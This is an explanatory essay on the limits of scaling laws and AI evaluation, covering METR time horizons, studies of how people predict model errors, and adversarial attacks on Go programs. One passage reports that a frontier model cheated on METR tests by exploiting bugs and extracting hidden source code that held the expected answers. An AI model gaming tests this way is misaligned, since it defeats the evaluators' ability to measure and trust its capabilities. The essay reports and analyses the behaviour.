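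Zhengxiao Du and colleagues defended a version of emergence in 2024 by training models of several sizes and plotting benchmark scores against loss instead of size. On some benchmarks, scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then improved. This happened under continuous metrics too, so the choice of metric can't be the whole explanation. The threshold is specific to their training text and tokens, so others couldn't apply it directly to a different model.

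Schaeffer and colleagues seem to be right about many of the published examples. But a person who needs a correct sum gets no benefit from nine right digits out of ten, so for that person the jump in usefulness is real. Their argument implies that we can anticipate the jump by measuring p while the score is still near zero, but only if somebody has thought of the task and can define partial success for it. On a multiple-choice test, for instance, the score also depends on how much probability the model gives to the specific wrong answers listed, which a smooth law for the right answer doesn't predict.

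### Task length as a measure of difficulty

A benchmark score gives little information about tasks outside the benchmark. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, proposed a more general scale in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). It timed people with relevant expertise on a range of software and reasoning tasks, and found that their times strongly predicted whether a model would succeed. METR covered this wide range by combining three sets of tasks, according to Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*. One set consists of 66 single steps of software work that take a person between 1 and 30 seconds, and another contains research problems that can take an expert eight hours.

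For each model, METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from 1 to 0, to success against the logarithm of human time, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. One can write it as

probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the time a task takes a person, h is the model's time horizon and b is the steepness of the curve. When t equals h the probability is 50%, whatever b is.

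The ratio t/h is dimensionless and, unlike a network's depth divided by its width, varies from task to task. This makes it a natural candidate for marking where to stop expecting a model to succeed. Whether it works as well as a Knudsen number depends on how much other factors affect the result.

### Claude Opus 4.5

On METR's original set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, had a 50% horizon of 289 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. An 80% success rate means odds of 4 to 1, so (27/289)^b = ¼, which gives b = 0.58.

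For comparison, suppose that a model has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in every minute of a task. Its chance of finishing then halves with each additional h minutes:

probability of success = 2^(−t/h)

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, suggested this model in 2025. It uses the same calculation as the ten-token example, with minutes in place of tokens. With h = 289 minutes, success should be 80% at 93 minutes.

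| Probability of success | Task length on METR's curve | Task length with a constant failure rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 95% | 2 minutes | 21 minutes |
| 80% | 27 minutes | 93 minutes |
| 50% | 289 minutes | 289 minutes |
| 20% | 52 hours | 11 hours |

Opus 4.5 was thus less reliable on short tasks, and more reliable on long ones, than a constant failure rate implies. One possible reason is that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. If the model's chance of success halved every 35 minutes on half of the tasks and every 5,000 minutes on the other half, its average success rate would be 79% at 27 minutes and 48% at 289 minutes, very close to the measured values. Each task has a constant failure rate in this example, but no single rate fits the combined results.

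If that is roughly what happens, t/h resembles an aircraft's overall Knudsen number, which doesn't reflect conditions in the shock wave in front of the aircraft. The ratio t/h predicts an average well but may be badly misleading for a particular task.

The steepness b also varies between models. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) quotes METR's time horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5 as 137 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%, which makes b about 0.81. On tasks a tenth as long as a model's 50% horizon, GPT-5 should therefore succeed 87% of the time and Opus 4.5 79% of the time. The 50% horizon more than doubled from GPT-5 to Opus 4.5, while the 80% horizon rose by two minutes.

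In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects that a 50% threshold does not address reliability at all. The objection is strong for Opus 4.5, since METR's curve implies that a user who needed 95% success could hand over only two-minute tasks. That estimate is doubtful, however, because the curve has just two adjustable numbers, so results on long tasks affect what it gives for short ones. Measuring the 95% horizon properly would require running many short tasks and counting the failures.

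### Where the measurement fails

To locate a model's horizon, METR needs tasks both shorter and longer than it. If the model solves nearly all the tasks, the curve could cross 50% almost anywhere beyond the longest ones.

In January 2026 METR introduced a larger set of tasks, which raised the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. People had been timed on only five of those 31, and METR estimated the rest. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the new set as "nearly saturated". METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released that month, but Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. He concludes that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration was real or a statistical artefact.

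In the spring Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model, reached "at least 16 hours". METR regards values above 16 hours as unreliable because, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, only five of the 228 tasks are that long. A rough calculation shows how little five tasks can determine. Suppose all five take exactly 16 hours and the curve is as steep as Opus 4.5's.

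| Tasks solved | Horizon these tasks would imply |
| --- | --- |
| 2 of 5 | 8 hours |
| 3 of 5 | 32 hours |
| 4 of 5 | 171 hours |

The shorter tasks also constrain the curve, so METR's actual uncertainty is smaller than this. But one lucky or unlucky result can still change the estimate noticeably.

Cheating is another problem. In June 2026, METR detected more cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same setup. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test or uses a forbidden strategy instead of solving the task. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

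The horizon ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270, depending on whether METR counted those attempts as failures, as successes, or not at all. The Decoder reports that METR considers none of these values a reliable measure of what the model can do. More tasks of the same kind wouldn't have resolved the problem, because the results depend on what counts as success.

### The end of the scale and the end of the law

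Mercury freezes at −39 °C, so a mercury thermometer cannot measure an Arctic night at −50 °C, but that failure is not evidence about how cold the air can get. METR's 16-hour warning similarly marks where its set of tasks stops giving useful readings. METR can state this limit in numbers because it knows how many tasks of each length the set contains. The warning does not show that models have stopped improving, or that the time a task takes humans has stopped predicting whether models succeed.

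Researchers can see an empirical law fail only where they can still measure what it predicts. They could measure training loss well at every size they tried, and better measurements showed that Kaplan's rule for dividing a computing budget was wrong.

People also use horizons to extrapolate from one year's models to the next. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast that the best model at the end of the year would have a 50% horizon of 24 hours, with 15 and 40 hours as her 20th and 80th percentiles. The long-run trend of a little less than two doublings a year pointed to somewhat under 20 hours. In March, after the 12-hour result for Opus 4.6, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that her forecasts already felt much too conservative, though she did not take that figure literally.

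An exponential trend has a doubling time but no built-in end, and it doesn't show what drives it, so it's hard to know when the pace will change. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), METR concluded in a report of 5 November that progress at Anthropic, measured by well-specified tests, had become very roughly twice as fast, mostly because AI models were helping with the research. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, so outsiders can't check the estimate or its explanation.

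Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, doubts that such statements about pace have a clear meaning. A degree Celsius is always the same amount of warming, but nobody has shown that a doubling of task length, or a point on any benchmark, is always the same amount of improvement. This objection applies to claims that progress is speeding up or slowing down. It matters less when t/h is used as a guide to a single model, because the curve then only has to predict success rates, which researchers can check directly.

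### Newer tests and real work

METR has since tried several ways to measure performance beyond the end of its scale. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes one of them, the "expenditure horizon", which is the budget at which an AI and human researchers achieve the same improvement. The test is to speed up the training of a small language model, and human researchers spend about $2,500 for each 1% gain. Six AI models had expenditure horizons between $0 and $3,300. The test is harder to saturate than a pass-or-fail one because it measures the degree of improvement. In September, METR evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks, including a version of this speed-up problem and a set of conceptual arguments.

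On 20 November METR extended the time-horizon scale. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also "getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review report, says that the update adds much longer tasks and that some capabilities are still growing exponentially.

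Two results in the same update may point to a limit of the law. METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. If people can do such work in less time than coding tasks that the same models finish easily, then human time is not enough to predict success, and predictions must also account for whether a computer can check the answer. Two tasks are weak evidence, and METR would need to vary length and checkability separately to confirm this.

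A plausible cause is that developers improve models by reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and is rewarded for each success. This is easiest where a program can recognize a correct answer, as in coding and mathematics, and most of METR's original tasks were also scored automatically. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* lists automatic scoring among several ways the tasks differ from real work, and adds that METR timed a small and unrepresentative group of people. METR had already acknowledged the differences between its tasks and real work.

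Internal company data suggest a large gap. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that between March and October 2026, the rate at which the company's agents completed real research tasks without help rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. A logistic curve through the two October figures, with each placed at the logarithmic midpoint of its range, reaches 50% at about 2.2 hours and 80% at about 16 minutes.

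In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam also arrives at 16 minutes for OpenAI, after adjusting for ambiguous or impossible requests, and at 9 minutes for Google. He compares these with 80% horizons extrapolated from METR's results and finds the extrapolations 33 and 41 times too long. Part of the gap arises because METR timed capable programmers who were new to the problem, and Naam notes that a specialist might be up to ten times faster. The rest presumably reflects messier tasks and stricter standards for success.

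So a horizon measured on one kind of work can't be assumed to hold for another. Even within OpenAI, agents succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but 35% of those that involved launching one and 25% of those that required code for running finished models.

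## Human expectations of what a language model will get right

An AI agent can be reliable at one kind of work and unreliable at another, so users need to know which kind they are giving it. Few users have a benchmark for their own tasks, so they watch a model answer some questions and guess how it will do on others. Economists and computer scientists have begun to measure how good those guesses are.

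It is hard to predict what a language model will get right because its abilities are uneven, a pattern researchers call a jagged frontier. A model may write in dozens of languages and still miscount the letters in a common word.

### Generalizing from one answer to another

*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) uses the term "human generalization function" for the rule by which people predict what a model will get right. The function takes a question, a model's answer to it and a second question, and returns a person's belief that the model will answer the second question correctly.

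To measure it, they asked people how likely an unnamed language model was to get a question right. They then showed people how a model had answered a different question and let them revise their estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks, ranging from law and economics to logic puzzles. Most random pairs of questions didn't change anyone's estimate, so the team collected the data in rounds. After each round, they trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict which pairs would change people's estimates, and used more of those pairs in the next round. They collected 18,972 examples in total.

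People generalize in fairly predictable ways. Given one pair that changed beliefs and one that didn't, BERT gave the first a higher score 81% of the time. A formula that ignored the text scored 60%, and guessing would give 50%. This measure, the AUROC, probably overstates how well BERT predicts belief changes here, because the test left out the difficult middle. Two thirds of the test pairs came from the 1% rated most likely to change beliefs, and the rest came from the bottom 1%. Only 43% of the test pairs changed beliefs, so at least a third of the top-rated ones did not.

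A more capable model can serve its users worse if they generalize wrongly about what it can do. Suppose one model can do arithmetic but no other mathematics, and its users know this. A second model can also do multivariable calculus, but not simpler single-variable calculus. Users who see it solve the advanced problems will probably trust it with all three. If the three come up equally often, a third of its answers will be wrong. Users of the weaker model will get no wrong answers because they give it only arithmetic.

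Real models make this sort of mistake. Meta's Llama-2 70B correctly tracked which positions football players held after a series of swaps, then failed a puzzle with almost the same wording. People who had seen the first answer had raised their estimate of how likely the model was to get the second right.

To find out how much this matters overall, Vafa and colleagues scored eight models, with BERT's estimates standing in for people's beliefs. Let y be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let b be the believed probability that the answer will be correct. Each question contributes

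yb + α(1 − y)(1 − b)

The first term increases with trust in right answers, and the second increases with distrust of wrong ones. The number α is the ratio of the harm from a mistaken use to the harm from a missed opportunity. Someone with a given α should use the model only if b is at least α/(1 + α), which is 50% for α = 1 and 99% for α = 99.

| Model | Score at 50% threshold | 90% | 95% | 99% |
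| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alpaca (7 billion weights) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.392 |
| Llama-2 (70 billion weights) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.381 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.386 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 scored highest of the eight models at the 50% threshold and lowest at 99%. Vafa and colleagues conclude that large models can give people false confidence when mistakes have serious consequences.

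The calculus example shows that a better model can be worse to use, but the reversal is not strong enough evidence to show that GPT-4 was. All eight scores at 99% lie between 0.379 and 0.392, and they come from only 500 sampled pairs of questions, so some of the ranking may be chance. At that threshold the score depends almost entirely on the wrong answers. A score near 0.38 means people would have given any model's wrong answers a little over a 60% chance of being right. The score also divides out the number of mistakes. If one model errs on 20 questions in 100 and another on 60, and people trust the wrong answers equally, both get about the same score at 99%, although the first does a third of the damage.

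The framework also assumes that people use a model where they believe it will succeed, but everyday use may be less deliberate. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), almost no participants predicted they would use AI to find another word for "enjoy", but 54% of those given the task did. More than a fifth used it to work out what day comes two days after Monday.

### Human difficulty as a guide

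People tend to assume that problems that are hard for people are also hard for machines. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, tested this assumption with 414 problems from an international school mathematics test. ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, solved 82% of them and the average person 67%. ChatGPT's success on a problem was not correlated with how many people failed it, but participants expected it to be. For every ten-percentage-point increase in the human failure rate, they lowered their estimate of the chance of a correct answer by 6.5 points for a randomly chosen person and by 3.2 points for ChatGPT. They seem to have known that ChatGPT was different from a person, but they adjusted for only about half of the difference.

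A second experiment gave people a chance to learn. They delegated 60 problems, one at a time, to a human or to the AI, and saw whether their choice succeeded. Colours marked the problems as one of two types:

| Type of problem | Human success | AI success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Easy for people | 78% | 66% |
| Hard for people | 23% | 66% |

The best policy was to give the AI only the hard tasks. At the end of the experiment, 34% of participants chose the AI for every task. When the experimenters presented the AI as a "black box", without a name or a typing animation, the figure fell to 15%.

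Dreyfuss and Raux attribute the over-use to projection. A person who sees the AI do well on hard problems infers that it has high general ability and so must be better at the easy ones too. The difference between the two presentations supports this, though some participants may have had bad luck. Someone who split the 30 easy problems evenly between human and AI would see the AI do at least as well about 30% of the time, because 15 trials each are too few to reliably distinguish 78% from 66%.

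Projection can also make people reject a good system. In a field experiment, researchers showed parents real answers from a parenting-advice chatbot. The answers were equally useless, but some were sensible misunderstandings and others were bizarre. After seeing the bizarre answers, 39% chose to receive a link to the chatbot, compared with 49% after the sensible ones. The chatbot was highly accurate overall, and a bizarre mistake was weaker evidence about its quality than it would have been about a human adviser's.

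Human expectations do help predict where models fail when the questions span a wider range of difficulty. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) tested 32 models from three families on additions, anagrams, geography, science questions and practical tasks such as reformatting data. They rated the difficulty of the questions from 0 to 100, based on how often people expected an average person to fail. Models nearly always did worse as difficulty rose. This is consistent with the result for school mathematics, because additions of 1 to 100 digits cover a much wider range of difficulty than a school test, and a trend can disappear within a narrow range.

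But the models still made errors on easy questions. No model in the LLaMA family got 60% right at the lowest difficulty, after a correction for guessing in the science questions. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on medium and hard questions. Its near-perfect score on easy science questions was an exception.

The Knudsen number is useful partly because the error of the fluid equations shrinks towards zero as the number falls. Human difficulty lacks this property, because choosing easier questions reduced these models' error only to a certain level, which for many tasks was too high for anyone who needed reliable answers.

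Newer models in the study also declined fewer questions and gave plausible wrong answers instead. People checking the answers often accepted wrong ones. Both the model's errors and the checkers' errors were rare only for easy additions and a wider range of anagrams, mostly because such answers are easy to verify.

People may be able to cope with a pattern of errors they find strange, as long as the pattern is clear. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 people an AI tool that drew diagrams. It made one, three or five errors in ten attempts, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants could then bid to use the tool on further diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success. They bid an average of 23 cents after errors on simple diagrams and 25 cents after errors on complex ones,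 a difference that could be due to chance.

Anthis and colleagues suggest that two things matter: whether a tool's abilities match what people expect, and how clearly people can see where those abilities end. A calculator is nothing like a person, since it is superb at arithmetic and can do nothing else, but nobody is confused about when to use one. In their experiment both kinds of error followed an easy rule. The participants still reacted weakly to the number of errors. Between a 10% and a 50% error rate, the expected reward fell by 20 cents and the average bid by only 6. (They had to write their own instructions for the tool, so they had reason to bid below the expected reward in every group.)

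### Models from 2025 and 2026

The 2024 results of Zhou and colleagues do not cover models that reason at length before answering or use outside tools. Later studies cover some of these models, but none repeats the test with the same scale of human difficulty.

*Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025), from Google DeepMind, found that reasoning models still failed at easy counting, logic and planning problems, often because they took statistical shortcuts or lost track of a long text. It also introduced a set of famous puzzles altered to make the answers trivial, but making a puzzle easier did not necessarily help the models.

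The largest gap is in vision. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) tested six models on 85 visual questions of 17 kinds, such as counting the loops in a tangle. Three people averaged 96.1%. The best model, GPT-5.5, scored 10.6%, and Claude Fable 5, which does very well at reasoning and coding, scored 3.5%. Three people are a small comparison group, but the difference is too large to depend on the group's size. The designers picked tasks that people find easy, so the result shows that a large mismatch exists but not how common it is.

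Results were more favourable on written questions. In *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics*, from September 2026, all five models came close to a perfect score. Their few errors were concentrated in questions about combining probabilities and about knowledge that is still changing, which an expert could learn to watch for. The models also tended to give the same wrong answers, so asking a second model would have been a poor check, whereas in the visual test different models succeeded on largely different questions.

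A more accurate model does not necessarily make more human-like errors. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) compared 142 people with 46 models on everyday questions of cause and effect. Many models made errors similar to people's. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2 were more accurate than the people, with 90% and 87% correct, but their answers matched the human pattern less well. Someone who predicts failures from what people find hard would find these two models harder to predict, although they fail less often.

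The type of training also affects how closely a model's accuracy tracks people's. *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (2026) tested people and models on code deliberately made hard to read. For four fairly small reasoning models, the correlation between human and model accuracy ranged from 0.30 to 0.47. For models trained specifically on code, or mainly to follow instructions, it was near zero. Even at 0.47, the human ranking of the tasks accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in the model's ranking.

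Models now fail at fewer of the written questions that people find easy, so the mismatch has narrowed in that sense. But these studies give little sign that the remaining failures follow more closely what people find difficult, and the results for cause and effect suggest that the strongest models' failures follow it less closely.

### Predicting failures from the question

If how hard people find a question doesn't reliably predict whether a language model will answer it correctly, a computer program might. *PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025) pairs each language model with an assessor, a second program that estimates from the question alone whether the model will answer correctly. It scores the pair together, because scoring predictability alone would give the top score to a model that always fails.

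The assessor rejects every question on which its estimate is below a cut-off, which rises until the model's accuracy on the remaining questions reaches a required level, such as 90%. The share of questions that remain is the predictably valid region. It is a domain of validity with a stated tolerance and a measured size.

Pacchiardi and colleagues combined 41 models with 12 simple assessors trained on exam-style questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. Most assessors were barely better than guessing, and the best reached an AUROC near 0.7. The best pairs of model and assessor did well when the required accuracy was 80%, but this is a modest requirement because the best model was already right 75% of the time. At 90% the region was much smaller, and above 95% it was close to zero for every pair. On a benchmark the assessors had not trained on, the regions were smaller again, and different pairs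 did best.

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, tried to base the prediction on quantities people can understand. They wrote rubrics for 18 demands a question can make, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of natural science, or how unusual the question is. A language model rated 16,108 questions on each scale, from 0 for no demand to 5 or more.

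The same scales describe the models being tested. A model's ability on a scale is the demand level at which it answers half the questions correctly, like a 50% time horizon. Suppose a model's abilities on four scales are 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a question's demands are 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model should fail because the question's demand on the second scale is 4 and the model's ability is only 2. Each model therefore has 18 limits, one per scale, similar to how chiral effective theory has different breakdown scales for different quantities.

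To make the predictions, the team trained a statistical program on the demand ratings and each model's past results. Across 15 models, its AUROC averaged 0.84 on familiar tasks, 0.81 on tasks left out of its training, and 0.75 on whole benchmarks left out. A predictor that used a fine-tuned language model did equally well on familiar tasks but dropped to 0.79 on new ones. Predictions for reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1, worsened most on new benchmarks.

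The demand ratings explain at most part of the improvement over PredictaBoard's 0.7. On these same familiar tasks, an assessor given only a numerical summary of the words, much like PredictaBoard's, also reached about 0.8. Presumably failures are easier to pick out in a collection that mixes very easy and very hard questions. The ratings made a clearer difference on unfamiliar tasks, where the word-based assessor fell to 0.74.

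The program's probabilities were also accurate on average, off by about one percentage point on familiar tasks and four on new benchmarks. This accuracy helps estimate how many of 1,000 answers will be wrong, but it doesn't identify which ones.

A rough calculation shows how hard the second problem is. Assume a model is right 75% of the time, and the assessor's scores for right and wrong answers follow two bell curves of equal width. The table gives the share of answers one could accept while keeping the required accuracy.

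| Required accuracy | AUROC 0.70 | AUROC 0.75 | AUROC 0.84 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 82% | 87% | 92% |
| 90% | 24% | 41% | 65% |
| 95% | 3% | 12% | 39% |
| 99% | 0.001% | 0.1% | 6% |

An assessor that does reasonably well on average can leave almost nothing to rely on when the tolerance is strict. Real scores don't follow exact bell curves, but the first column resembles the PredictaBoard results.

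A model seems to have only a small advantage in predicting whether its own answers will be correct. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) trained Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B each to predict, from a question alone, both its own success and the other's. Llama predicted Qwen's success about as well as Qwen did, and the reverse also held. A predictor trained on the past answers of many models did better than one trained on a single model's.

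### When experience makes intuition trustworthy

Users have long experience with their own tasks, which these programs lack. Whether it helps depends on the kind of experience. Kahneman and Klein, two psychologists who had expected to disagree about expert intuition, agreed in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) that it should be trusted only when the environment is regular enough to be predictable and the expert has had the opportunity to learn its regularities. They add that an expert's confidence is not a reliable sign of accuracy.

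Klein had studied fire commanders, who could often tell that a house was about to collapse and usually needed to consider only one plan. Other researchers found intensive care nurses who recognized infections in newborns before blood tests showed them, although the nurses couldn't at first explain how. Kahneman, by contrast, had assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army as a young man, and felt strongly that he could foresee how each would do. Results from the training school showed that the assessments were nearly worthless, but the feeling persisted, and he named it the illusion of validity.

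A programmer who uses one model every day to write database queries finds out within seconds if a query fails to run, and after a few weeks she may have a good sense of which requests lead to this error. If a query runs but leaves out some of the records, she may never find out. Her intuition therefore meets the second condition only for queries that fail to run. Likewise, the people who accepted wrong answers in the 2024 study by Zhou and colleagues couldn't learn from errors they didn't notice.

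Her environment may also be less regular than it seems. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same request can succeed one day and fail the next. *Beyond accuracy*, a study from July 2026, ran twelve models three times each on a medical assessment task. Several were flawless on one run and failed completely on another. Developers also update their models, which can change the pattern she has learned.

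The feedback condition can be put in numbers. Suppose she wants to stop checking a certain kind of query once she is confident that fewer than 1% are wrong. If the true error rate is ε, the chance of seeing n correct answers in a row is (1 − ε)ⁿ, or about e^(−nε). This falls below 5% when

nε > 3

With ε = 0.01, she needs about 300 checked answers without an error. At 20 queries a day, that takes 15 working days. For a job she gives the model twice a week, it takes almost three years, and she will probably be using a different model by then.

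Someone judging in 2026 whether a model due in 2029 will deceive its developers has no observations of that model. Experience with earlier models helps only to the extent that the new one resembles them, and the forecaster has to judge that resemblance too. Forecasts of measured quantities can be checked sooner. Cotra's forecast of time horizons, for instance, will turn out right or wrong within the year. But one outcome a year is much slower feedback than a programmer gets, and the trend may change before anyone has learned much from the results.

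### Where the next misjudgment will fall

The product nε is a dimensionless parameter with a threshold, and calculating it requires no theory of language models. But it measures whether a person has enough evidence about one kind of task, and it assumes that all the tasks counted are alike. People often misjudge which tasks are alike. Llama-2 solved one of the two football puzzles and failed the other, though anyone would have put them in the same category. For a gas, kinetic theory explains why two flows with the same shape and Knudsen number depart from the fluid equations in the same way. Demand ratings are an attempt at something similar for questions, but two questions with identical ratings can still have different outcomes.

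Kahneman and Klein's conditions have no cut-off either. One could measure the regularity of the environment by how well the best available assessor predicts a model's success, and the opportunity to learn by the number of outcomes checked. These measures would help in comparing two jobs, but they would not show that the programmer can trust her intuition about a particular query.

Predicting a person's next misjudgment would require finding questions where the person's trust is high and the model's chance of success is low. BERT could estimate the person's trust, and an assessor could estimate the model's chance of success. Vafa and colleagues used only the first kind of estimate, which they compared with answers the models had already given. A predictor that combined both could probably identify types of question on which people are too trusting. On single questions, it would miss many failures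 and do worse on unfamiliar tasks, as assessors do.

Its warnings would also change the beliefs it predicts. If people learned that a model that has solved an economics problem often still fails at simple arithmetic, they would stop trusting its arithmetic, and the researchers would have to collect new data on what people believe.

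## Judging systems stronger than the judge: chess and Go programs

A programmer can check a model's database queries because she can tell a right answer from a wrong one. Checking becomes harder when the system is better than every available checker. Chess and Go players have dealt with such systems for longer than anyone else. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players of his generation, in 2016. Both games also have a standard measure of how much stronger one player is than another.

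### Rating gaps

The physicist and chess master Arpad Elo devised this measure around 1960. A player's rating rises after results that are better than expected and falls after worse ones. If one player's rating is D points above the opponent's, then

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½.

| Rating gap | Stronger player's expected score | Odds |
| --- | --- | --- |
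| 200 | 76.0% | 3.2 to 1 |
| 400 | 90.9% | 10 to 1 |
| 800 | 99.0% | 100 to 1 |

The odds, 10^(D/400), are a dimensionless parameter. The formula has the same S-shape as METR's curve for task length, and it assumes that odds multiply. If Ann is rated 400 points above Ben, and Ben 400 above Carl, Ann should have odds of 100 to 1 against Carl even if they have never played.

*To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts DeepMind's chess program AlphaZero at about 3,500 points and a grandmaster at about 2,500. By Elo's formula, the grandmaster should score about one point in 317 games. The post's author would bet their life savings that AlphaZero would win 100 games before all the world's grandmasters, choosing one move a day together, won a single game. By the same formula, AlphaZero would have only a 73% chance of doing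 this against a 2,500-point team if there were no draws. Draws would improve its chances, because they would account for most of the grandmasters' points, but a team with a day for each move would also play well above 2,500.

### What a rating gap leaves out

A rating gap predicts who will win, but not which moves the winner will play. Yudkowsky has pointed out that anyone who could predict every move of a stronger chess player could play just as well by making the predicted moves.

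The gap also doesn't show whether a human's verdict on a particular position is right. Suppose a Go player makes a losing error on 5% of moves and the opponent never does. The weaker player gets through 100 moves without a losing error in only 0.6% of games, so someone who loses nearly every game can still be right about most positions.

Sometimes nearly all the experts are wrong about a program's move. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. They capture stones by surrounding them, and the player who controls more of the board wins. On move 37 of its second game against Lee Sedol, AlphaGo placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, diagonally above one of Lee's stones. Professionals avoided such moves because they let the opponent take solid territory along the side. One English-language commentator called it a very strange move, and the other thought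 it was a mistake. Lee took more than ten minutes to reply, and he lost the game.

*AI Finds A Way* (2026) says the move "defied centuries of conventional wisdom" and opened up new strategies for human players. AlphaGo's win alone is weak evidence that the move was good, since AlphaGo might well have won with an ordinary one. Strong players later studied and used the idea, which is better evidence.

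Part of DeepMind's AlphaGo had learned to imitate human players, and it put the chance of a human choosing the move at about 1 in 10,000. Such a low probability isn't enough to show where expert intuition fails, because there were more than 300 empty points on the board, and a human would have been just as unlikely to choose many of the really bad ones. In the fourth game, the only one Lee won, he played a move with odds of about 1 in 10,000. AlphaGo answered it badly, and its estimate of its own winning chances stayed near 70% for several moves before collapsing.

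### How a weak player beats KataGo

KataGo is the strongest Go program whose code is public. Its neural network proposes moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search then explores how the game might continue. The number of visits measures how much KataGo searches before each move.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an adversary program solely to beat KataGo. Go programs normally learn by playing against themselves, but the adversary played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It started with random weights against an early, weak version of KataGo and moved on to stronger versions as it began to win.

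The first adversary exploited the scoring rules by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while some of the adversary's doomed stones were still on the board. Under the rules for computer Go, those stones kept KataGo from scoring the territory around them. Wang and colleagues blocked this by forbidding KataGo to pass while passing could still affect the result, and the adversary then lost all 1,000 test games.

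Training again produced a different attack. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, describes it. The adversary builds a small group of stones, which KataGo surrounds. The adversary then surrounds KataGo's ring from outside and captures it. KataGo has many chances to save the ring but doesn't take them. In most of the games it lost, its estimate of its winning chances was above 99% until shortly before the end, often until one move before the capture.

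This adversary won 97% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, a setting at which Wang and colleagues consider KataGo much stronger than the best humans. The adversary still won 72% of games at ten million visits, when KataGo takes more than an hour per move on a good home computer, though that figure comes from only 50 games. Training the adversary took 14% as much computing power as training KataGo.

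The adversary is a poor Go player and loses to amateurs. But it wins 97% of its games against KataGo, so by Elo's formula it should be rated about 600 points above KataGo, and the amateurs who beat it should be rated higher still. Yet KataGo easily beats those amateurs, so giving each player a single rating cannot fit all three results.

People can use the attack too. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned it from game records and, without a computer's help, won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, an advantage that would let a human professional beat practically any opponent. Other players have used the attack against several other leading Go programs.

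KataGo had been public since 2019, and many professionals used it, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the flaw before. KataGo's overall rating did not reveal the flaw, just as an aircraft's overall Knudsen number does not reveal the much higher number inside the shock wave. A ring of stones around an enemy group is a local warning sign, but nobody knew to look for it until a program had lost because of it.

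### Three defences

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of the program's practice games from positions with such rings. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but Wang and colleagues trained it further and it began winning again. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested later versions of this defence, along with two other defences. The table gives the win rate of a ring attack trained against each version.

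| Version under attack | Visits | Attack's win rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, May 2023, practice on rings | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023, more practice | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024, still more practice | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| New program built on a transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

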